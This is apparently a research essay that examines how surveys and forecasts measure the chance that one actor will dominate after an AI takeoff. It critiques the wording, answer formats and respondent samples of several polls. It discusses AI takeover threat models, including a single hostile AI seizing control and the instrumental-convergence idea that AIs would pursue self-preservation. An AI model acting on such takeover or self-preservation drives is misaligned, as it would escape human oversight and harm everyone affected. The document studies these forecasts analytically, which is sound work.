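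He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier, as the Germany of 1939 might have conquered the world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage, and technology companies often have leads of that size. He thought a company could keep such a lead because leaks would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought the company would not have to sell its inventions straight away, since DeepMind's parent company had covered DeepMind's losses for years.

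Readers disputed several of these steps. One doubted the German example, arguing that the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel for the tanks of 1939. Another pointed out that the thirty-year figure came from countries, while a project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had a similarly tiny share of Mexico's wealth and population when he landed, and ruled the country three years later.

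Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could, because a company that hoards its inventions earns less than rivals that sell theirs, buys less computing power and falls behind. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole AI economy to fund one secret project.

He then found a larger mistake himself, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose every project discovers 100 ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone then discovers 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

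This removes most of the advantage he had expected from speed. After a tenfold acceleration, the leader needs three years instead of thirty, but its three-year lead has shrunk to 0.3 years. The lead is still a tenth of the time the leader needs, as it was before the takeoff. The corrected model is therefore close to the uniform speed-up reply.

The result changes if the leader makes most of its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compared this case to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, the gap in seconds shrinks, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.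 On this view, whether one actor dominates depends on how concentrated the research is as well as how long the takeoff lasts. He still tentatively thought that dominance was more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

An advantage might also be temporary and not produce a dominant actor. One reader expected several AIs to have a decisive advantage at different times but not use it, because none could be sure of success.

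### What a survey would have to ask

A respondent's overall probability of one dominant actor depends on three other numbers:

P(one actor) = P(fast) × P(one actor | fast) + P(slow) × P(one actor | slow)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(one actor | fast) is the probability of one dominant actor if takeoff is fast. P(slow) is 1 − P(fast), so "slow" covers every takeoff that isn't fast. In an invented example, a respondent gives a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, and a 70% chance of one dominant actor if takeoff is fast and 20% if it is slow. Her overall probability of one dominant actor is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35, or 35%. The gap between 70% and 20% measures how strongly she links speed to dominance.

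Researchers can't calculate that gap if a survey collects only the 30% and the 35%. The three hypothetical respondents below would all give the same answers.

| Respondent | Fast takeoff | One actor if fast | One actor if slow | One actor overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 20% | 35% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| C | 30% | 14% | 44% | 35% |

One person might think a fast takeoff makes a single dominant actor more likely, and another might think speed is irrelevant. A third might expect a fast takeoff to provoke a war that nobody wins, and a slow one to give the strongest country time to consolidate its position.

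Comparing respondents gives a little evidence about whether they think a fast takeoff makes one dominant actor more likely. If everyone shared A's two conditional probabilities and disagreed only about takeoff, someone ten percentage points more confident in a fast takeoff would be five points more confident in one dominant actor. But people also disagree about those conditional probabilities. Someone who finds dramatic futures plausible might rate both outcomes as likely without thinking that one leads to the other.

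A survey could ask about this link directly. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of human extinction from AI. A surveyor could apply the same method to dominance, with takeoff speed as one of the questions. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, already treats speed and dominance as independent. It builds five scenarios from whether progress is fast or gradual and whether control is centralised or spread among competitors. In one, a few companies come to dominate the market with AI agents that still need human oversight.

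Kokotajlo's 30% is one of the few published estimates of the chance that one actor will dominate after a slow takeoff. He gave no matching figure for a fast one, and he later withdrew the argument behind the 30%. Combining surveys can't fill the gap, because they asked different people. Conference authors gave a median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, while a separate group on LessWrong gave a decisive advantage 62%. It is also unclear whether the 69% of safety researchers who had lowered their estimate for a single-AI takeover had changed their minds about speed.

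### Takeoff ratings in the 2022 survey

Kilian's respondents rated both takeoff speed and the distribution of AI. They rated the two moderate takeoffs most likely and the fast takeoff highest in impact.

| Takeoff | Duration on the Google form | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Hours to weeks | 45 | 88 |
| Moderate, uncontrolled | Months to years | 55 | 60 |
| Moderate, competitive | Months to years | 55 | 50 |
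| Slow | Decades or longer | 33 | 20 |

Kilian and colleagues describe centralised control as comparable to a fast takeoff, and both have low average likelihoods, 38 for centralised control and 45 for a fast takeoff. But these averages don't show whether the people who expected a fast takeoff also expected centralised control. The surveyors' combined scores, 41.5 for a fast takeoff with centralised control and 55.5 for one with several leading companies, don't show this either, because each is only the average of the two options' likelihoods.

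They also calculated correlations, which run from −1, when one rating falls as another rises, to 1, when the two rise and fall together. For each of their 14 dimensions, they first averaged each respondent's ratings of the rival options, which hides the option the respondent favoured. For example, a respondent who scores open access at 75.5, several leading companies at 50.5 and centralised control at 25.5 averages 50.5. A respondent who reverses these scores and considers centralised control the most likely has the same average.

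Averaging a respondent's ratings within each dimension removes their preference among the options but keeps their habit of choosing high or low ratings. Someone who readily chooses "likely" will have a high average for takeoff, distribution and every other dimension. This may explain why so many dimensions are strongly correlated, including distribution with race dynamics (0.97) and takeoff with technical risk (0.96). These correlations don't show whether people who expect a fast takeoff also expect one dominant actor.

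The correlations also combine ratings of likelihood and impact. A respondent who thinks that a fast takeoff and centralised control would both be disastrous therefore adds to the correlation between them, even if she expects neither. Fewer people rated impact than likelihood, so some respondents could contribute only likelihood ratings.

### What the two clusters have in common

The most suggestive result comes from the individual options. Kilian and colleagues linked strongly correlated options in a network, then used an algorithm to divide it into two clusters with many links inside each and fewer between them. Fast takeoff and centralised control fell into one cluster, and multipolar and decentralised control into the other.

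This may not show that respondents linked speed with dominance, because a comparison of the clusters with the published ratings points to a different explanation. The labels differ slightly between the two lists, but 33 options can be matched.

| | Cluster with fast takeoff | Cluster with multipolar control |
|---|---|---|
| Matched options | 16 | 17 |
| Average impact | 73 | 32 |
| Range of impact | 53 to 88 | 12 to 56 |
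| Average likelihood | 49 | 55 |
| Range of likelihood | 27 to 70 | 37 to 78 |

The two clusters barely overlap in impact but overlap heavily in likelihood. The first includes an arms race, weak governance and AI that seeks influence. The second includes international cooperation, strong governance and ideal safety standards. Respondents seem to have separated the bad futures from the better ones. Fast takeoff and centralised control may be in the same cluster only because both are alarming.

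The takeoff options also don't divide as the argument from speed would predict. Kilian and colleagues describe the second cluster as tending towards slower takeoffs or distributed outcomes, but they list no takeoff option among its members. The closest is the arrival of advanced AI in more than 40 years, which concerns when it arrives, not how quickly it then improves. The uncontrolled moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, is in the first cluster with the fast takeoff and centralised control.

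The wording of the form could have created a link between fast takeoff and one dominant actor even if respondents had none in mind. On the form, Kilian described the competitive moderate takeoff as "actively pursued for competition (multipolar)", so anyone who thought a multipolar distribution likely had a reason to rate this takeoff highly too, whatever they believed about speed. He called the fast option the standard "foom" scenario, in which one AI improves itself explosively. The definitions in the published appendix use neither "multipolar" nor "foom".

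The individual likelihood ratings would allow a fairer test. An analyst could leave out the impact ratings, subtract each person's average from their answers to remove any tendency to rate everything high or low, and correlate fast takeoff with centralised control. With 79 people, a correlation above about 0.22 would be hard to attribute to chance. It would still not be a conditional probability, and the wording problem would remain.

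### Named answers on LessWrong

*AGI Predictions*, a 2020 LessWrong post, came closer to measuring the link between takeoff speed and dominance. It asked how likely AGI was to cause an existential catastrophe after a slow takeoff and after a fast one, using Christiano's measure of takeoff speed, which is based on how quickly world output doubles. It would have measured the link if it had asked the same two questions about a decisive strategic advantage.

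Respondents answered the takeoff question and the decisive-advantage question separately. The bars showed their names, so anyone in 2020 could have matched each person's answers to the two questions. Ought's tool also let people download a question's forecasts as a spreadsheet.

The published figures can't be used to tell whether people who expect a fast takeoff also expect one dominant actor. The surviving database copy has no names, and no comment under the post gives one person's answers to both questions. By 2025, the site's prediction feature was no longer linked to Elicit, Ought's forecasting service, according to a LessWrong developer in *2025 prediction thread 1*. Pairing the answers would require the names from the original bars or a saved download, and no published pairing is known. A new poll could collect the same information more cleanly, because readers can now choose to hide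 other people's predictions until they have made their own.

The 62% average for a decisive advantage limits what respondents could have believed. If, for illustration, they gave a fast takeoff an average probability of 30%, fast takeoffs could account for at most 30 of the 62 points, even if respondents were certain that every fast takeoff would end in a decisive advantage. At least 32 points would have to come from the 70% of cases without a fast takeoff, which implies a probability of at least about 46% in those cases. Fast takeoffs could account for the whole 62% only if respondents gave them an average probability of at least 62%.

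Anyone who obtained the names would need to check which version of the takeoff question each person had answered. The original asked about world GDP *growth* doubling, but its author meant GDP itself. Growth could double from 0.5% to 1% a year after a recession. After a reader spotted the error, the author added corrected versions of the takeoff and catastrophe questions and left the old ones up because people had already answered them.

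It is hard to answer these questions with consistent conditional probabilities. The commenter whose intuitive answer didn't match his other three noticed that the probability of catastrophe after a fast takeoff follows from the overall probability of catastrophe, the probability of a slow takeoff and the probability of catastrophe after a slow one. He replaced his intuitive 41% with the implied 47.6%. Another reader objected that the commenter had changed that answer only because its question came last, and recommended adjusting all four until they were consistent and each still seemed as plausible as possible.

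That is good advice, because calculating the last answer from the others can magnify small errors. If someone gives 30% to a catastrophe overall, 80% to a slow takeoff and 25% to a catastrophe after a slow takeoff, the implied chance of a catastrophe after a fast takeoff is (0.30 − 0.80 × 0.25) / 0.20, or 50%. If the overall estimate were 28% instead, the implied chance would be 40%. A gap like the commenter's, between 41% and 47.6%, could come from a change of a point or two in one of his other answers.

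The calculation also assumes that one of the two takeoffs must happen. Another commenter gave a lot of probability to AI killing everyone before output had risen that fast. The equation then needs a third term for the futures that Christiano's measure misses. An equation for the probability of one dominant actor would need the same term, because those futures include some of the clearest cases of a single winner.

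## How much do wording and the choice of respondents change the answers?

The surveys and forecasts on dominance used six different questions in total. The table leaves out the June 2026 statement that Brazilek and colleagues put to EA Forum readers, because it assumed a multipolar world and was about how much value such a world would lose.

| Question | What counts as dominance | How long it must last | Who may hold it | What respondents assume | Answer format |
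|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong poll, 2020 | Advantages sufficient for complete world domination | No minimum | One AGI or AGI project | Nothing, not even that AGI arrives | Probability, with earlier answers and names on view |
| Survey of safety researchers, 2021 | Ability to dominate the world completely | In effect for ever, since the future loses most of its value | One AI system with hostile goals | AI has caused an existential catastrophe | Share of 100%, split among six options |
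| Kilian's survey, 2022 | A significant lead (other versions differ) | No minimum | One organisation (in one version, a group or system) | AI can transform the world and improve itself, and no other catastrophe interferes | Verbal rating of each option separately |
| Metaculus, singleton | A singleton, as opposed to a multipolar world | Due to resolve in 2050 | Any single agency | Transformative AI | Probability, open to revision |
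| Metaculus, one company | Dominating the world economy | One date, five years after AGI | One AI company | AGI has arrived and has not wiped out humanity | Probability, open to revision |
| Manifold | More power than any one government | Long enough to outgrow every government before a rival appears | One superintelligence | Nothing | Price in play money |

### How the same beliefs produce different numbers

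Respondents should give a lower number when the test of dominance is stricter. A project that could dominate the whole world must also have a significant lead, so a consistent respondent can't think world dominance is more likely than a significant lead. Yet LessWrong readers gave a decisive advantage an average of 62%, while Kilian's respondents gave concentrated control an average score of 38. Kilian asked about the time when advanced AI arrives, and a project could pull ahead later, which may explain some of the gap. But he also told respondents to assume that AI can improve itself, which should have narrowed the gap. Differences in the respondents and the rating scales probably account for much of the rest.

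Asking about lasting dominance should also lower the probabilities people give. Someone might see a 40% chance of one project gaining a decisive advantage but expect half of such projects to lose it or leave it unused. She would then give a lasting unipolar outcome a 20% chance.

The effect of "who may hold it" and "what respondents assume" is easier to see with an invented respondent. She pictures 100 futures in which AGI arrives:

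- In 10, a single AI takes over and everyone dies.
- In 10, AI kills everyone in some other way and nobody ends up in charge.
- In 15, people survive and one actor becomes dominant. In 4 of these it is a company.
- In 65, people survive and several powers persist.

The wording of a question can change a respondent's answer even when her beliefs stay the same. Suppose she imagines 100 equally likely futures, and one actor dominates in 25 of them. If a surveyor asks how likely one dominant actor is, she says 25%. If he tells her to assume that humanity survives, she discards 20 futures and says 19% (15 / 80). If he keeps that assumption and asks only about a dominant company, she says 5% (4 / 80). If he instead tells her to assume that AI has caused a catastrophe, she says 50% (10 / 20).

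The deadline in a question can also change the answers. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For a wider set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, their estimates were 40% and 30%. The estimates were closer partly because the second question covered more outcomes, but Karger, the institute's research director, concluded that much of the disagreement was about when AI will become dangerous. People might differ about dominance in the same way. Someone who expects a century of rival powers followed by one dominant actor should give a low probability of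 dominance by 2050 and a high one for "eventually".

The format matters as well, which is why Kilian's independent ratings need rescaling before anyone compares them with the shares from the 2021 survey.

### Percentages against odds

The Institute also tested how much the answer format can matter. Alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

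The Institute then gave the same group a new form that listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These medians were lower than the earlier ones by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

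The new form switched from percentages to odds and also added the list of events. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), readers disagreed about which change had mattered. One argued that people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections, so each format suggests its own range of numbers. Another suspected that the list had mattered, and proposed testing this by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group odds next to ordinary events, such as a die landing on five.

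A later trial by Karger's team suggests that the list had at least some effect. When the team removed the rarest events, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have wanted to say that the risk was as low as the form allowed. For some people, the number mainly expresses an attitude. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

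It is unclear whether specialists would be as easily swayed. When Rodriguez and Harris published the interview in 2024, the Institute had not tried the odds form on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller could transform the estimates.

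Wording probably has little effect on mid-range estimates of the chance that one actor will dominate. Someone who thinks a single winner is about as likely as not has little reason to change her mind after reading the odds of being struck by lightning. Low estimates are more sensitive to wording, such as the 3% to 7% that Metaculus forecasters gave to one company dominating the economy, or the shares of 5% or less that a quarter of safety researchers gave to a single hostile AI. Some of these people may have meant one in thirty and others "hardly any chance", but the two look alike because people mostly answer in whole percentages.

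### Forecasting a vote instead of an event

In 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, company staff, superforecasters and members of the public. The first round included three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human programmer and develops new cures for cancer. The "moderate" scenario lies in between, and respondents had no fourth option. The Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

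A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), made two objections. The first was that the slowest option described a great deal of progress. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no option that matched their view, and the label "slow" may have nudged everyone else towards faster forecasts. This objection holds even if AI has since progressed faster than the slow scenario, because respondents in 2025 could not have known that it would.

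One of the researchers behind the panel replied, also in a personal capacity, that the instructions asked which scenario matched best, so "slow" included anything slower. The researcher said that adding scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. They agreed that the report should have said "best matching" when it gave the results.

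The critic's second, more damaging objection was that respondents had forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, but the Institute had reported their answers as probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. A respondent who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would pick "slow" and one who was 99% sure would both have written 30%.

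The Institute asked experts to predict how a panel would vote so that it could reward accuracy. A forecast about which scenario "best matches" reality can't be scored until somebody decides which one did, and the panel's vote decides that. After the second objection, the Institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Because no instrument can measure dominance, surveyors may be tempted to ask respondents what share of experts will say that one actor is dominant. The answers can understate how much respondents disagree about whether one actor will be dominant. Suppose a respondent gives a probability *p* to one actor being dominant in 2040, and expects a share *a* of experts to say so if it is true and a share *b* if it is false. She should then predict a vote of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. In general, this equals *p* only if experts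 always judge correctly, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.1, a respondent who is 90% confident of dominance predicts 73%, and one who is 10% confident predicts 17%, so their forecasts differ by 56 percentage points while their beliefs differ by 80.

The critic also cited a change of wording in the surveys of AI authors. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some questions about HLMI, which it defines in terms of *tasks*, and others about the full automation of every *occupation*. The median date for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. The LEAP researcher answered that people can reasonably dispute whether the two mean the same thing. That is true, but a reader who saw only one of the dates would not know how much the wording changed the answer.

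LEAP has since covered subjects related to dominance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round on AI-driven research and the valuations of technology companies, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one that included democratic backsliding in the largest economies. None of these subjects is a proxy for dominance, because five AI companies could all become vastly more valuable, and a country can lose its democracy without gaining power over its neighbours.

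### Who replies

The tournament shows how much the choice of respondents matters when the wording stays the same. Its superforecasters initially gave a median 0.5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and its AI experts gave 6%. After months of debate, with cash prizes for persuasive arguments, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The 22 people in the later project spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and hardly converged, though Karger thought they understood each other's arguments by the end. They estimated that even the most informative short-term question they could find would close only about one point of a 25-point gap.

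Who counts as an expert matters. According to the tournament's report, 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that experts who sign up for a long online debate about existential risk are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and suggested personality tests to check.

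The sources on dominance and takeoff drew on invited specialists, self-selected forum readers and forecasters, conference authors, and, in Kilian's survey, a mix of self-rated experts and enthusiasts. The 2021 survey of invited specialists probably represents the safety field of the time fairly well, but few outright sceptics work in that field. The surveys of conference authors reached the widest range of opinion, but most invitees did not reply.

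Low response rates matter most when the questions put people off. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to answer AI Impacts' 2023 questions after reading them. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that human-level AI will be built. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, did not reply because she doesn't usually do unpaid work for strangers. She guessed that junior researchers and people keen to have their voices heard would be over-represented. Katja Grace defended asking about extinction in at least one survey, and her team had invited more people from more conferences in response to earlier complaints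 about the sample.

Suppose 15% of researchers reply to a survey, and 30% of them expect one dominant actor, compared with 10% of those who didn't reply. The true figure for the profession would be 13% (0.15 × 30 + 0.85 × 10). If those who didn't reply were instead more likely to expect one dominant actor, the true figure would be above 30%. Without some information about the people who don't reply, even a large sample can't show how far the survey result is from the true figure.

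### What AI experts know about safety arguments

Another limitation of conference authors as judges of dominance is that many have never studied the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry.

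Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. The share who had never heard of an idea, or had only heard of it, was 33% for the alignment problem, 58% for scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that is better than they are at a task), 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal to have AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more). Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which conflicts with the 63% figure. The 21% is more likely the share who said they knew it at least fairly well.

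The most relevant term Field tested is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Many arguments that an AI would try to take over depend on it. Field did not test "singleton" or "decisive strategic advantage", but most of the respondents did not know instrumental convergence, so most probably don't know those terms either. A surveyor who uses them with conference authors will have to define them, and the definitions will strongly affect the answers.

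The respondents who worried least about AI also knew the least about AI safety ideas. Field suggests that people should start by explaining the concepts, but being worried could also give people more reason to read about the subject. His sample included too few safety researchers to settle this, only about ten, mostly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Field also found that respondents fell into two clusters. Some see future AI as a tool that its owners can switch off, and others see it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. This split should affect answers differently depending on who the question allows to hold power (the "who may hold it" column of the table). Someone in the first cluster has little reason to expect an AI system to rule the world but could easily expect a company or a state to do so with AI's help. If a survey asks only about a single AI, her low answer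 will look like a forecast that no single actor will dominate.

### A panel and a summit

In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, put a second set of statements to EA Forum readers. None of the fifteen that CaML also posted on LessWrong is about a single dominant actor. The poll is still useful, because a panel of 14 researchers had already answered all but one of the statements, so there are two groups to compare on nearly the same text. (CaML added clarifications after hearing from the panel.)

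The groups differed most on whether, at the margin, work on futures with vast amounts of suffering is more important than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum −1.2. They also differed on whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their inner workings. Eighty-four per cent of forum voters thought they will, while the panel was close to evenly split.

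CaML called the panellists core researchers and mentioned only near the end of its results that they were probably more interested in suffering and non-human welfare than most people in the field. Commenter Howie Lempel thought this badly understated the problem. By his count, about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or digital minds, one focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually concerned with suffering. He doubted anyone would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on such things. CaML accepted the point and offered to move the caveat to the top, but still saw value in a panel of people who had thought deeply about these subjects.

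A panel like this one would probably skew answers about dominance too. Dawn Drescher, one of the 14, wrote in June that vast suffering is far more likely in a multipolar world. A commenter on the July poll thought it would most likely come from competitors who expand without limit. People who study suffering may therefore judge a multipolar future more harshly than other alignment researchers do. That wouldn't necessarily change how likely they think it is, but it would affect their answers to a question that doesn't separate how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be.

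Vague wording and an unusual sample can also make each other worse. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the July poll, said his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on how the terms were defined, and recommended writing every statement precisely enough for the forecasting site Metaculus. Woodward replied that more detail might make the poll less accessible. Another reader changed an answer considerably after a comment showed him he had misunderstood the statement. People who never read the comments left their votes as they were. A vote in the middle of the scale could mean either that the respondent had considered the statement and settled on 50% or that they had no idea.

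An earlier survey, from February 2026, had more prominent respondents, who had been invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Of these, 59 agreed to make their answers public. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 (the median was 25%), the likely date of AGI, and which problems deserve more resources, but they did not ask how likely a single dominant actor is.

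The closest item was about takeovers by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for this problem, the clearest preference in the survey, while the group leaned slightly towards spending less on takeovers by misaligned AI. Neither result is a forecast, because respondents could want more money for a neglected problem while thinking it less likely than a takeover by misaligned AI. A permanent dictatorship in one country would also still leave the world multipolar.

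One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, given them memos that promoted concern about human takeovers, and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes had decided which memos were most prominent, and that many had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. Another commenter listed five other schools of thought about AI risk, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, and an attendee estimated that about half of them had been decently represented.

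### Whose views are missing

The respondents to every question in the table were mostly Western and English-speaking. Kilian acknowledged this bias in his sample, and the forums and forecasting sites work in English. AI Impacts' surveys probably include some Chinese researchers, since they publish at the conferences from which it recruits, but its published results don't cover dominance. If one state does become dominant, the United States and China are the obvious candidates, and people in each may judge the two countries' chances differently.

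Government officials are another gap in the surveys. They know more than academics do about whether a state would nationalise a leading laboratory, restrict its exports or share its models with allies, and any of these could decide whether a company's lead becomes a country's. Surveys of policy specialists come closer to this group. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reported on a survey of 350 experts, who named regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, as one of their top concerns. That concern would apply as much to five companies as to one.

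Staff at the leading companies may have the most relevant knowledge, because they see models before release. They know how far their employer's best private system is ahead of its public one, but not what rivals are holding back. They also have reasons not to answer candidly, since many own shares in the company and have signed confidentiality agreements. An anonymous survey of staff at several companies, with the same question at each about how far the private system is ahead, would partly solve these problems.
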